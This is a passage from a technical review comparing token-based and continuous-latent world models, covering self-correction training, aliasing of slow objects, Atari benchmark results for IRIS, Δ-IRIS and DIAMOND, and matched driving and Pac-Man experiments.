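The team then tuned the number of bins for the token models and the noise for the continuous ones. The continuous models had lower error at every amount of training data. Without noise, they could have higher error than the best token models when data were plentiful, the setting where Vafa and colleagues had found tokens better. The comparison favours the continuous models in one respect, because the token models trained only on clean histories. It also uses evenly spaced bins for two coordinates, not a learned codebook for images, and the orbits contain no randomness. Still, the comparison shows that an advantage of tokens can disappear once the continuous model has some training in correcting its own errors.

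A token can't be slightly noisy, because its index is either right or wrong. The program can mask some context tokens, which shows the model where information is missing, or replace them with other tokens without marking the change. Replacement is closer to what happens in a rollout, where wrong tokens are also unmarked. Binary codes allow smaller errors, since flipping a few bits gives a code that is still partly right.

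Infinity uses a training method called bitwise self-correction. The model builds an image in stages, and the tokens of each stage encode what the earlier stages left out. During training, the program flips a random share of the bits in each stage, up to a maximum $p$, then recomputes the input and target of the next stage so that the target includes a correction for the resulting errors.

| Training | FID |
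|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 9.76 |
| Flipped bits, targets unchanged | 9.69 |
| Flipped bits, targets recomputed, $p$ = 10% | 3.45 |
| The same, $p$ = 20% | 3.48 |
| The same, $p$ = 30% | 3.33 |

Flipping bits without new targets had almost no benefit, because the later stages learned to work around the errors instead of correcting them. Swapping tokens may still help in a world model where each frame has its own complete set of tokens, because the true next frame is already a corrected target. These results are for still images, but *InfinityStar* (2025) applied the same procedure to video.

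Other methods train the model on history that contains its own errors, an approach often known as self-forcing. In *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025), a video model with continuous latents partly regenerates the history frames before it learns to predict from them. After this training, errors stayed nearly constant over the rollout. One setting controls how much of the history the model regenerates. With too little, training remains close to teacher forcing, and with too much, the video's content can drift away from what came before. The model also needs a period of ordinary teacher forcing first, because its early outputs are too poor to learn from.

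*Rethinking Training Dynamics in Scale-wise Autoregressive Generation* (2025) found that naive training on self-generated inputs also caused drift and made errors grow in image generators that work in stages. Its solution first makes predictions from true inputs, then feeds those predictions back to the model, which keeps the model's inputs close to real ones.

A practical advantage of continuous latents is that training can pass gradients back through a whole rollout, so an error at step five adjusts the predictions at steps one to four. Token models need a workaround, such as DC-MPC's straight-through approximation or Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

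Gradients through the rollout do not always help, though. Zhang and colleagues trained SALT and LeWM on either single steps or five-step rollouts, with the same data and training budget. The table gives the average planning success over their four tasks.

| Training | LeWM | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Five-step rollouts | 77.8% | 92.7% |

With single-step training the two models performed almost equally, so the affine transition helped little by itself. Rollout training raised SALT's score by 8.3 points and lowered LeWM's by 4.9.

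## Small objects, slow motion and states that share a token

Training on imperfect histories teaches a model to recover from its own errors, but it cannot restore information that the tokenizer removed. A tokenizer can drop a detail because it barely affects the reconstruction error, or give the same tokens to two states with different futures, which is called aliasing.

### Details that cost little to drop

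A white ball 2 pixels high and 2 wide covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a black 64 × 64 frame. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a reconstruction without the ball has a mean squared error of about 0.001, which is about the same as for a brightness error of 0.03 at every pixel. A tokenizer with few bits can therefore reduce its error as much by matching the background shade slightly better as by encoding the ball, even if the whole game depends on the ball.

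Under squared error, a ball drawn in the wrong place gives twice the error of a missing one, because the picture is wrong both where the ball should be and where it was drawn. If the token records only that the ball is somewhere in a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the decoder minimises its expected error by outputting the average over all possible positions, a smear with at most 8 per cent of the ball's brightness. The ball therefore almost vanishes even though the token encodes its block. Perceptual and adversarial losses discourage such smears, but they cannot give the decoder the ball's position within the block.

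Losing a detail, such as the shade of a distant wall, does no harm if nothing later depends on it. Aliasing is harmful by definition. It can be hard to spot because a ball drawn half a cell from its true position looks fine in a still image.

### Why aliasing looks like chance

Let $s$ be the true state, $z(s)$ its token and $f(s)$ the state that follows in a world without randomness. The best prediction a model can make from the token alone is

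$$P(z' \mid z) = \sum_{s\,:\; z(s)=z,\; z(f(s))=z'} P(s \mid z)$$

When states that share the token $z$ lead to different next tokens, the probability of each of those next tokens given $z$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The apparent randomness comes from $P(s \mid z)$, the share of each hidden state among the training examples with that token. More data or a larger network will not remove it, because the missing information is not in the input.

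A ball that moves 0.3 cells to the right per frame enters the next cell if it has already covered at least 0.7 of the current one. If the ball's positions in the training examples are spread evenly over the cell, this happens in 30 per cent of them. When the token records only which cell the ball is in, a model that sees one frame therefore learns that the ball stays with probability 0.7. The model's loss cannot fall below 0.88 bits per frame, although the ball moves at a constant speed.

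Greedy decoding always picks "stays", so the ball never moves. In the previous section, rounding to a codeword removed errors because the true state always lay on a codeword. Here the ball moves less than half the distance between codewords in one frame, so rounding removes the motion. A model of driving video is similarly biased towards copying the last frame's tokens.

Sampling gets the average speed right. Over 100 frames, the sampled ball moves 30 cells on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6$ cells. The real ball moves exactly 30, so about one rollout in twenty ends more than 9 cells from the correct position. The sampled motion is also less regular, because the real ball spends three or four frames in every cell, while about three quarters of the sampled stays are shorter or longer.

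This effect can also arise without tokens. In Parisot and colleagues' maze, the spheres' positions and velocities exactly determine their motion, but the velocity of a sphere that has just come into view is unknown, whatever kind of latent the model uses.

### Recovering the position from earlier frames

A model that sees several frames can estimate the ball's position inside the cell from the time since its last crossing. In its first frame in a new cell, the ball has covered less than 0.3 of the cell, so it will stay there for the next two frames. In its third frame it has covered between 0.6 and 0.9, and it leaves in the next frame with probability 2/3. If it is still there in a fourth frame, it must leave in the one after.

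Four frames of context are enough to tell these cases apart. Uncertainty then remains only when the ball is in its third frame in a cell, which is 30 per cent of frames. More crossings narrow the position further, and ten frames determine it completely, provided the model has learned the speed. The table assumes 64 tokens per frame.

| Frames in the context | Tokens in the context | Lowest possible loss per frame |
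|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.88 bits |
| 2 | 128 | 0.69 bits |
| 4 | 256 | 0.28 bits |
| 7 | 448 | 0.20 bits |
| 10 | 640 | 0 |

With four frames, a sampled rollout of 100 frames still moves the ball 30 cells on average, but the standard deviation falls from 4.6 cells to about 0.8. Greedy decoding now moves the ball, but it always moves it to the next cell after the third frame, so the ball covers 33 cells instead of 30.

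Computation grows quickly with the number of frames, because attention in a Transformer compares every token with every other. Ten frames need ten times as many tokens as one and a hundred times as many comparisons. The model needs longer histories for slower objects. A ball that moves 0.05 cells per frame takes 20 frames to cross a cell, so a shorter context may contain no crossing. If the speed can vary, the model must infer it too, and similar speeds take many frames to tell apart. Balls moving at 0.30 and 0.31 cells per frame drift apart by only one cell in 100 frames.

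Finer codes would record the position directly, but any larger code is harder to predict. Some models instead keep the position in a continuous memory, such as Dreamer's recurrent state.

### IRIS and its sixteen tokens

The best-known tests of whether lost detail matters come from Atari games. In the 100,000-step benchmark, an agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers normalise each score so that games can be averaged:

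$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

The random and human reference scores are fixed, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists them for all 26 games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, they are 1.7 and 30.5, so a score of 83.7 normalises to 2.85. A few very high scores can dominate the mean over games, so many papers also report the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages only the middle half of the results.

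IRIS, a token-based agent from 2022, had a mean human-normalised score of 1.046 and an IQM of 0.501. It encoded each 64 × 64 frame as 16 tokens, each chosen from 512 codewords, for a total of 144 bits per frame. A Transformer then predicted the tokens one by one from the last 20 frames. Micheli and colleagues reported that 16 tokens were too few for some games. The agent saw only the reconstructed frames, and in Alien these often left out the player, changed colours and misplaced rewards.

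Retraining IRIS on three games with 64 tokens per frame raised all three scores. The reconstructions of Alien became correct, but its score rose only from 420 to 570, so the game was probably hard to learn for other reasons. The score rose from 854 to 1,890 on Asterix, in which the player collects rewards and avoids similar-looking enemies, and from 53 to 283 on Bank Heist. The larger code lengthened the Transformer's input from 340 positions to 1,300, so attention makes about 15 times as many comparisons.

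Another of the team's experiments suggests that the code did not cause the low scores. With 10 million steps of play instead of 100,000 and the same 16 tokens, the score rose to 6,861 on Asterix and 922 on Bank Heist. The tokenizer also trained on more frames, so it may have encoded them better. Still, 16 tokens can clearly support much better play than IRIS managed in two hours.

### Δ-IRIS: encoding only the change

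Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2024), in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization*, kept the tokens but reduced what they had to encode. Their agent, Δ-IRIS, also gives the previous frame and the action to both the encoder and the decoder, so the tokens need to record only what these do not already determine. Four tokens per frame, each chosen from 1,024 codewords (40 bits in total), were enough.

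The Δ-IRIS paper compares reconstructions in Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax-classic is based. The squared error was 0.0075 for IRIS with 16 tokens, 0.0017 for IRIS with 64 and 0.00019 for Δ-IRIS with 4. To find out what the four tokens encoded, the researchers replaced them with random ones during a rollout. The map, player movement and crafting stayed correct, but cows and skeletons appeared and disappeared incoherently. The decoder had therefore learned the predictable parts of the game, while the tokens encoded the chance events.

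This design also changes the slow-ball problem. The decoder receives a picture that shows the ball's exact position, so it can shift the ball by 0.3 cells without a token for the movement. In a rollout, however, that picture is the model's own previous output. The position is therefore stored in continuous pixel values, and small errors in it can accumulate, as in any continuous model.

With change tokens alone, the Transformer would have to add up every movement since the first frame to know whether an enemy and the player are on the same square. Micheli and colleagues found this much harder to learn than predicting ordinary image tokens. They therefore added a continuous summary of each frame, computed by a small convolutional network, to the Transformer's input. These summaries don't need to be quantised because the model never has to predict them. Without them, the next-token loss rose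 from 1.57 to 1.73, the player passed through walls and water in rollouts, and the agent's return after 10 million frames fell from 16.1 to 12.6.

Δ-IRIS's training loss included a penalty on the largest error at any single pixel, which discourages the model from neglecting details that barely affect the average error. Removing the penalty slightly improved the average squared error, from 0.000185 to 0.000178, but raised the worst-pixel error from 0.018 to 0.031. Comparing the two versions by average error alone would have favoured the one that was worse at small objects.

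On the Atari benchmark, Δ-IRIS had a mean of 1.39 and an IQM of 0.65. Its Breakout score of 302 contributes 0.40 to that mean and accounts for most of its lead over IRIS. Scores also improved greatly in the two games that had gained most from 64 tokens, rising to 2,492 in Asterix and 1,148 in Bank Heist.

### DIAMOND: diffusion on the pixels

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, argued that compact discrete codes may discard details that an agent needs, such as a traffic light or a distant pedestrian. Their agent, DIAMOND, uses a diffusion model to generate each 64 × 64 frame directly as pixels from the recent frames and actions, with no codebook or latent. Micheli and Fleuret, who had earlier built a world model with discrete codes, also worked on DIAMOND, so they knew both designs well.

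DIAMOND had a mean of 1.459, at the time the best for an agent trained entirely inside a world model, and an IQM of 0.641. Alonso and colleagues singled out Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner as games where small details matter. They trained the world models of DIAMOND and IRIS on the same recordings of expert play and compared the generated frames. IRIS's frames had errors that DIAMOND's did not. In Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again. In Breakout, the bricks and the score changed for no reason, and in Road Runner, the small rewards on the road flickered.

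| Game | IRIS, 16 tokens | Δ-IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 2,492 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 302 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 10,414 | 20,673 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 1,148 | 20 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 533 | 288 |

Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner account for only about a third of DIAMOND's lead over IRIS in mean score. The rest came from games such as Krull, Gopher and Crazy Climber, where the paper does not attribute the gains to better detail. Exact pixels did not help in Bank Heist or Demon Attack. In Road Runner, DreamerV3 and STORM, a Transformer-based relative, scored 15,565 and 17,564 with sampled categorical latents, so discrete codes did not prevent a good result there.

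The two agents also differ in much more than discreteness. DIAMOND does not compress the frame, while IRIS reduces it to 144 bits. DIAMOND generates a frame in 3 passes through a convolutional network, and IRIS in 16 passes through a Transformer with more parameters. DIAMOND predicts rewards with a separate network, whereas in IRIS the Transformer that generates frames also predicts rewards. Both agents trained their policies in similar ways, so Alonso and colleagues could reasonably credit the world model for the better scores, but the comparison does not show which part of the world model was responsible.

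Tests in the DIAMOND paper show how much the generator matters when the representation stays the same. They compared two diffusion models with the same network, trained on the same 100,000 frames of Breakout. The standard version, which learns to predict the noise, drifted quickly with ten or fewer denoising steps per frame. At high noise levels, it can do well in training by copying its input, which is a poor start for generating a frame. DIAMOND's version learns to predict the clean image when the noise is strong, and its rollouts stayed stable for 1,000 frames even with one denoising step per frame. In Boxing, where the opponent's moves are unpredictable, the model blurred the possible outcomes together with one step but produced a sharp picture with three.

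A world model that keeps full detail in each frame still needs memory. A larger DIAMOND model, trained on the shooting game Counter-Strike, sometimes generated a different weapon or a different part of the map when a player walked up to a wall and lost sight of the surroundings.

### Token models since DIAMOND

By 2026, token models had overtaken DIAMOND on the benchmark's IQM. Simulus, a 2025 agent with VQ-VAE tokens, reached 0.990. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 1.092 by changing only how Simulus turns its predicted probabilities into tokens.

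Their method, ITC, addresses objects that vanish or appear twice because a Transformer samples each token of a frame independently. If a cow is equally likely to stay on its tile or step onto the next one, independent sampling produces two cows a quarter of the time and no cow a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues also show trees duplicating and disappearing in a DreamerV3 rollout.

ITC compares two sources for each position $j$ in the next frame. It can copy a token $u_i$ from position $i$ of the previous frame, or it can accept a new one from the Transformer. With $p_j$ for the Transformer's probabilities at position $j$, the scores for copying and for generating are:

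$$A^{\text{copy}}_{ij} = p_j(u_i) - c_d\,D(i,j), \qquad A^{\text{new}}_{j} = \max_k p_j(k) - c_w$$

$D$ is the squared distance between the two positions, and moves of more than two positions are not allowed. The constant $c_d$ penalises long moves, and $c_w$ penalises new tokens. A solver then finds the assignment with the highest total score that uses each old token at most once, so it cannot copy one cow to two tiles.

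The rule can leave slow objects frozen. If the Transformer sees only one frame and gives "stays" a probability of 0.7, copying the ball and the background in place scores 0.7 for each position, more than any alternative, so the ball would never move, just as with greedy decoding. ITC still needs a Transformer with enough history to predict when the ball will cross into the next position.

On Craftax-classic, ITC achieved 72.5 per cent of the maximum return, compared with 67.4 per cent for Dedieu and colleagues' agent. Most of that gain came from a better encoding of each token's position in space and time. When Kim and colleagues reran the older agent, this encoding raised its return from 68.6 to 71.9 per cent, and the assignment step added another 0.6 points. The Atari comparison better isolates the effect of the assignment step, because nothing else changed.

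| Agent | Prediction | Asterix | Breakout | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS (2022) | 16 tokens per frame | 854 | 84 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Δ-IRIS (2024) | 4 tokens for the change | 2,492 | 302 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Pixels, by diffusion | 3,699 | 133 | 1.46 | 0.64 |
| Simulus (2025) | Tokens | 1,369 | 149 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| Simulus with ITC (2026) | Tokens | 1,610 | 75 | 1.62 | 1.09 |

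Small differences in this table mean little. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives DreamerV3 a mean of 1.25, while Alonso and colleagues' table gives it 1.10, probably because they used results from different versions of the agent. That difference is twice the gap between the means of DIAMOND and Δ-IRIS. The 2026 token agent's lead over DIAMOND also partly reflects DIAMOND's age. *JEDI* (2026), a newer diffusion design, moves the diffusion from pixels into a continuous latent that it trains together with the rest of the model.

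### Codes or generators

Token models no longer trail on the benchmark as a whole, and most of the evidence suggests that they trailed earlier because of the generator and its training. Simulus has about twice the IQM of IRIS although both use VQ-VAE tokens, and ITC improved Simulus further without changing the tokenizer or the Transformer. Δ-IRIS matched DIAMOND's IQM with 40 bits per frame, but its decoder also received the previous frame, so the tokens did not have to encode all the detail.

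Asterix is the exception, where DIAMOND still scores 2.3 times as much as Simulus with ITC. Giving IRIS four times as many tokens more than doubled its score, and Δ-IRIS, which reconstructs frames most accurately, has the best token-based result in the table. These results are consistent with a loss of detail in the codes but do not prove it, since IRIS with 16 tokens passed DIAMOND's score once it had 100 times as much experience.

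A student project came closer to changing only the latent. Mitrea (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Discrete Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained world models on recordings of a simplified, deterministic Breakout and used them for planning. The dynamics model had no memory, so it could not use earlier frames to recover information the latent had lost. The model with categorical latents planned worse than the one with continuous latents and was harder to train, although it predicted unseen transitions better. The study covers one small game, and the training loss changed along with the latent.

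Parisot and colleagues avoided the problem in their version of Pac-Man by giving the token models a lossless code, so that any remaining difference could not come from lost detail. Their lossy maze tokens did little harm over long rollouts, but they warn that compression may matter more where the dynamics depend on fine visual detail. Asterix is such a case because its enemies and rewards look alike, but no one has run the same generator on it with both lossy and lossless codes.

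## Discrete and continuous models compared on the same tasks

The Atari scores cannot show which kind of latent predicts better, because the agents differ in many other ways. Two studies compared the two kinds more directly and got opposite results. In 2025, Mousakhan and colleagues trained a discrete and a continuous driving model on latents from the same tokenizer, and the continuous model performed much better. In November 2026, Parisot and colleagues trained four very small models on two simple games, and the discrete token models performed better, most clearly when training was short.

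### One tokenizer, two driving models

The driving study set out to explain a fault in Vista and GEM, two public video diffusion models. Both handle straight roads, but in turns their frames blur and the generated car tends to stop. GAIA-1, an unreleased token model from the company Wayve, did not show these problems. The team suspected that continuous latents might be the cause and built a matched pair of models to test this.

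The discrete and continuous models share a tokenizer with two encoders. One learns partly by imitating DINOv2 features and produces semantic latents, while the other produces latents for visual detail. Each outputs 16 numbers for every 16 × 16 patch of pixels and has its own codebook of 16,384 codewords. For the first 12 of 20 training epochs, the tokenizer replaced every latent with a codeword. After that, half of the training batches skipped this step, so the decoder learned to work from both quantised and unquantised latents. A frame of 512 × 288 pixels has 576 patches. The discrete model receives two 14-bit tokens per patch, or 16,128 bits per frame, while the continuous model receives the 32 unquantised numbers per patch.

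Both dynamics models are Transformers with the same general layout, and they predict the next frame from five earlier ones at five frames per second. The continuous model, Orbis, uses flow matching, and the discrete model, Orbis-MG, uses masked generation. The team also tuned each model's training. For Orbis, it removed the history from half of the training examples and added noise to the history in half of the rest. For Orbis-MG, it masked 10 per cent of the history's frames and 10 per cent of its tokens, and added a loss term that gives partial credit for tokens whose codewords resemble the right one. Because Orbis-MG's videos flickered, a separate network with 30 million weights smoothed them afterwards.

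On 20-second videos of turns, scored in four-second windows, Orbis had a lower FVD than Vista, GEM and Cosmos, a general video model from NVIDIA. Orbis-MG did poorly in the early windows but lost quality slowly, and in the last two windows it also beat all three. Since Orbis and Orbis-MG both got through long turns, continuous latents cannot be what made Vista and GEM fail. Mousakhan and colleagues suspect the cause is the pretrained video model that Vista and GEM were both built from, but did not test this.

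The smoothing network partly explains how Orbis-MG's scores change over time. It raised FVD for about the first six seconds and lowered it after that. Because the network outputs continuous latents, the discrete model's good late scores come partly from a continuous component, although the smoothed frames were never fed back into the rollout.

### Three tokenizers, two very different reactions

To find out how much the tokenizer matters, the team trained small versions of both models with three tokenizers. It trained them for one day on a single dataset at 256 × 256 pixels. The FVD scores cover 200 sequences of 60 frames, or 12 seconds each.

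| Tokenizer | Codewords | rFID | FVD, discrete | FVD, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pixels | 4,096 | 9.33 | 1331 | 240 |
| With DINOv2 features | 4,096 | 12.17 | 1214 | 249 |
| With DINOv2 features, split into semantic and detail latents | 2 × 4,096 | 9.10 | 533 | 246 |

The discrete model's FVD fell by 60 per cent from the worst tokenizer to the best, while the continuous model's scores stayed within 4 per cent of one another. Reconstruction quality was again a poor predictor of FVD, since the tokenizers in the top and bottom rows have nearly the same rFID. Mousakhan and colleagues conclude that continuous modelling is less brittle.

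A simpler reading of the continuous column is that the split mainly makes the codebook less harmful, which doesn't help a model that takes its latents from before the lookup and so never uses the codebook. The split also doubled the capacity from 12 to 24 bits per patch, so the gain in the bottom row could come from separating meaning and detail or just from having more bits. A single 24-bit codebook would need 16.8 million codewords, and the team did not try two codebooks without the DINOv2 features.

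The choice of latents can affect continuous models. In the same group's follow-up, Mittal and colleagues trained one flow-matching design on detailed latents and on abstract ones aligned with DINOv2. Over 16 seconds, the detailed latents gave a better FVD (170 against 490), but quality declined about half as fast with the abstract ones (an FVD-slope of 48 against 102). *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) replayed recorded robot actions in models trained on different latent spaces. On 96 per cent of 479 clips from outside the training distribution, both models with temporally trained latents stayed closer to the real video than all three models whose latents came from reconstruction training alone. So the three tokenizers in the Orbis test may have given the continuous model similar latents.

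### Copying the previous frame

Orbis-MG's videos stopped earlier on average than those of Orbis, and their length depended heavily on the sampling settings. To find out why, the team compared the model's predictions with the last context frame. The model repeated the token at the same position about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 29 per cent in real driving video.

Mousakhan and colleagues call copying the "most rewarding choice" in a discrete space. Two consecutive frames of a road differ slightly almost everywhere, but many patches still fall into the same codebook cell, so copying their tokens from the previous frame is exactly correct. Copying is rarely exactly correct for a continuous model, because the true vector has nearly always changed a little. Hiding parts of the history and giving partial credit for similar tokens reduced the copying but did not remove it. The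 discrete model, Orbis-MG, also missed small movements of objects, as one would expect when a slow object keeps the same token for several frames.

The decoding rule may be to blame as well. Suppose a patch keeps its token with probability 0.29 and otherwise changes to one of 20 others, each with probability 0.036. Change is more likely overall, but the old token is eight times as probable as any single alternative. Greedy decoding would copy it every time. Orbis-MG samples its tokens but, like other masked generators, keeps only the most probable draws in each pass. A drawn copy usually survives this selection, while a drawn change usually goes back for another attempt. If every change goes back once, the share of copies rises to

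$$0.29 + 0.71 \times 0.29 \approx 0.50$$

This shows that the selection rule can produce an excess of about the measured 45 per cent even when the model's probabilities are perfect, but it doesn't predict that figure, because real patches are not all alike. Mousakhan and colleagues did not separate the effect of the rule from that of the probabilities. The excess would also grow during a rollout, because copied tokens make the history look more static than the road was.

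Tokens are not the only cause of static predictions. *SilentWAM* (2026), which describes a driving planner, gives the same warning about next-frame prediction whenever neighbouring frames look alike, and its remedy is to mask several whole future frames at once. Driving models with continuous latents have a related fault, which Feng and Ao (2026), in *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene*, measured by asking models to predict the view at a speed the car never drove. For half speed, the right answer at step 24 is what the car recorded at step 12. They then computed how much of the true change in distance to the scene each model reproduced:

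| Video | Latent | Share of the true change at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| DrivingWorld | Tokens | 0.17 |
| Epona | Continuous | 0.18 |
| Orbis 2 | Continuous | 0.23 |
| Real video | | 0.64–0.73 |

Real video does not reach 1 because the network that estimates depth compresses distances.

Feng and Ao tested DrivingWorld by changing one component at a time. Passing real future frames through the tokenizer and back preserved most of the response to planned speed, at 0.65 compared with 0.72 for real video. The model's own response stayed at about 0.2 with greedy decoding and fell to 0.08 with lower-temperature sampling, which favours probable tokens. It rose to 0.61 when the model received real frames of the slower drive as context, so the history determined the motion, and neither the codebook nor the sampler caused the failure. This does not overturn the Orbis diagnosis, because DrivingWorld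 is a different model from Orbis-MG and ignoring a planned speed is a different failure from copying tokens.

### Four small models in Pac-Man

Parisot and colleagues separated two choices that Orbis had tied together: whether a model predicts token probabilities or continuous values, and whether it generates a frame patch by patch or as a whole. The whole-frame token model uses masked generation, like Orbis-MG, and the whole-frame flow model resembles Orbis. The patch-by-patch continuous model, a design the team had not found in any earlier world model, uses a Transformer to process the history and the finished patches, then a small flow-matching network to generate the next patch.

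Each of the four models had six Transformer blocks with a width of around 40, giving roughly 150,000 weights in the blocks. The team trained them on the same data with plain teacher forcing and measured training compute in PFLOPs ($10^{15}$ arithmetic operations).

The team divided the 64-cell Pac-Man grid into 16 patches of 2 × 2. Each cell has seven possible contents, so a patch has $7^4 = 2{,}401$ possible states. Each state gets its own token, so tokenisation loses no information. The flow models receive the same patches, each as 12 colour values.

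After 2 PFLOPs, all four models predicted the next step almost perfectly for Pac-Man, the walls and the pellets. They differed in how well they predicted the ghosts, which move at random. With greedy decoding, about 86 per cent of the patch-by-patch token model's rollouts had no violations after 64 steps, which corresponds to about one bad step in 420. At the largest budget, the masked token model had nearly caught up, the patch-by-patch flow model was still behind but improving, and the whole-frame flow model was far behind.

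Another test, after about 12 PFLOPs, varied the number and behaviour of the ghosts. Random ghosts pick any legal move. Fleeing ghosts pick the move that takes them furthest from Pac-Man and break ties at random. The table gives the percentage of valid rollouts, averaged over the 64 steps.

| Model | 1 random | 3 random | 5 random | 1 fleeing | 3 fleeing | 5 fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
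| Tokens, patch by patch, greedy | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 | 79.4 | 61.5 |
| Tokens, patch by patch, sampled | 92.2 | 73.9 | 52.6 | 98.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |
| Tokens, masked, greedy | 99.1 | 96.3 | 93.0 | 99.5 | 74.1 | 54.0 |
| Tokens, masked, sampled | 95.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 99.0 | 65.4 | 42.1 |
| Flow, patch by patch | 69.6 | 47.4 | 27.5 | 94.6 | 64.5 | 45.0 |
| Flow, whole frame | 60.2 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 99.2 | 56.5 | 34.2 |

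Flow models always sample because they start from random noise, so it is fairer to compare them with token models that also sample. With three random ghosts, the patch-by-patch token model leads the corresponding flow model by 50 points when it decodes greedily and by about 26 when it samples, so roughly half of the 50-point gap comes from greedy decoding. With five fleeing ghosts, the token model leads by 3 points when it samples.

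Rounding to valid states cannot explain the remaining gap, because the flow models' outputs were rounded too. The error-reset argument rests on a token model returning to the codebook at every step. In this experiment, the program did something equivalent for the flow models. After each frame, it replaced every generated cell colour with the nearest colour in the game's fixed palette and fed the corrected frame back as context. The flow models still fell behind, even though slightly wrong shades never reached the next step.

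Rounding cannot repair a cell that ends up closer to the wrong colour. If a flow model leaves a ghost half-formed in two neighbouring cells, rounding each cell separately may produce two ghosts or none. The team found that such structural errors accounted for much of the flow models' deficit in the tests with fleeing ghosts, especially for the whole-frame version. But with three fleeing ghosts, only 57 per cent of even the structurally sound rollouts from the patch-by-patch flow model obeyed the fleeing rule through step 64.

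The strictness of rollout validity does not explain the result either, because the flow models still broke the ghosts' rules throughout the rollout when the team scored each step independently of earlier errors. The flow models also had enough generation steps. Raising the number from 20 to 50 helped both versions, but going from 50 to 100 helped the patch-by-patch version a little and the whole-frame version hardly at all.

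### The calibration reversal

A valid ghost move can still come up too often or too rarely. To measure this, the team had each model predict the next frame 32 times from the same situation and compared the resulting ghost positions with the game's true probabilities, over 232 situations. After 10 PFLOPs the average total variation (0 is a perfect match) was:

| | Tokens, sampled | Flow matching |
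|---|---|---|
| Patch by patch | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Whole frame | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The patch-by-patch token model is narrowly the best, and the masked token model is by far the worst, although it breaks the rules much less often than either flow model. Even a perfect model would not score 0 with only 32 predictions per situation. If the three ghosts had 15 equally likely joint moves (an invented figure), a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.26 by chance. The three scores near 0.3 may be close to the best possible, and the differences between them mean little.

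Parisot and colleagues leave the masked model's poor calibration to future work, but their settings rule out one cause. A frame has 16 patches and the masked model made 16 passes, fixing one patch per pass, so it cannot have combined mismatched patches drawn at the same time. A likelier cause is the selection rule from the copying example, which keeps the most probable draw and redraws the others. This favours common outcomes over rare ones, which improves validity but harms calibration. With five random ghosts, the masked model did have more valid rollouts than the patch-by-patch token model when both sampled (71.4 against 52.6 per cent).

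Orbis-MG uses the same kind of rule. Mousakhan and colleagues therefore compared flow matching with the one discrete generator that Parisot and colleagues found to be badly calibrated, and did not include a patch-by-patch token model.

### The 3D maze

The maze has no random moves, so a model is uncertain only about what it has not seen. Instead of checking rules, the team measured exact colour accuracy in the next frame. Over 64 steps, they measured FVD and the share of pixels with the right class (wall, sphere or background).

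One version of the token models used a lossless code, a lookup table of 10,000 column patterns, and the other used a lossy code from the small VQ-VAE described at the start. The lossy code made colours in the next frame less accurate, while the lossless and flow models were both nearly perfect, but it had no consistent disadvantage over 64 steps. The token models led the flow models on both long-horizon measures at small compute budgets, but the flow models had closed most of the gap by 30 PFLOPs.

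Sampling gave the token models a much better FVD than greedy decoding, whereas in Pac-Man greedy decoding gave better validity. This makes sense because FVD penalises a lack of variety and the rule checker doesn't.

The maze is an easy test for lossy codes. Its lossless code takes at most 850 bits per frame and the lossy one 512, so the VQ-VAE had to discard relatively little information, and the images have no textures or shading. Missing a sphere also barely lowers the class score, since a sphere covering 8 × 8 pixels fills only 1.6 per cent of the frame. The team trained only one model of each kind for the maze, compared with three for Pac-Man, so the published maze error bars do not show variation between training runs.

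### Lossy codes against lossless ones

The two studies differ in more than their subjects:

| | Orbis study | Pac-Man and maze study |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Lossy, 28 bits per patch | Lossless, plus a lossy version in the maze |
| Discrete generators | Masked | Masked and patch by patch |
| Size of dynamics model | 469 million weights | About 150,000 weights in the blocks |
| Training data | 280 hours of video | Simulated play |
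| Noise in the training history | Yes | No |
| Main measures | FVD | Rule checks and calibration; FVD and pixel class in the maze |

Parisot and colleagues argue that loss of detail in the tokenizer makes it hard to attribute Orbis's win to better dynamics. Research on still images supports this argument. In *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that discrete latents usually have far fewer bits than continuous ones, counting 16 bits per continuous number. By this count, the Orbis patch has 512 bits in continuous form and 28 as tokens. When Yu, Liu and colleagues enlarged a discrete code but kept 256 tokens per image, its rFID was 0.50 at 64 bits per token and 0.33 at 256 bits, compared with 0.62 for the continuous latent of Stable Diffusion.

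Such codes are useful only if a model can predict them. An ordinary output layer became impractical beyond 18 bits per token, so the team replaced it with a small network that fills in the bits of each token over several passes. The resulting generator had an FID of 0.99 on ImageNet, better than the leading continuous generators.

The evidence is thinner for video. The Orbis tokenizer test fits the explanation, since doubling the bits more than halved the discrete model's FVD, but the test also changed the code's structure. In Craftax-classic, Dedieu and colleagues gained about six points of reward by storing exact tiles instead of learned codewords, but this also stabilised the codebook. The maze result is evidence against the explanation, with the reservations above. The missing experiments are a lossy code in Pac-Man, where the rule checker would detect the resulting errors, and a discrete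 driving model with several times as many bits.

### Scale and training history

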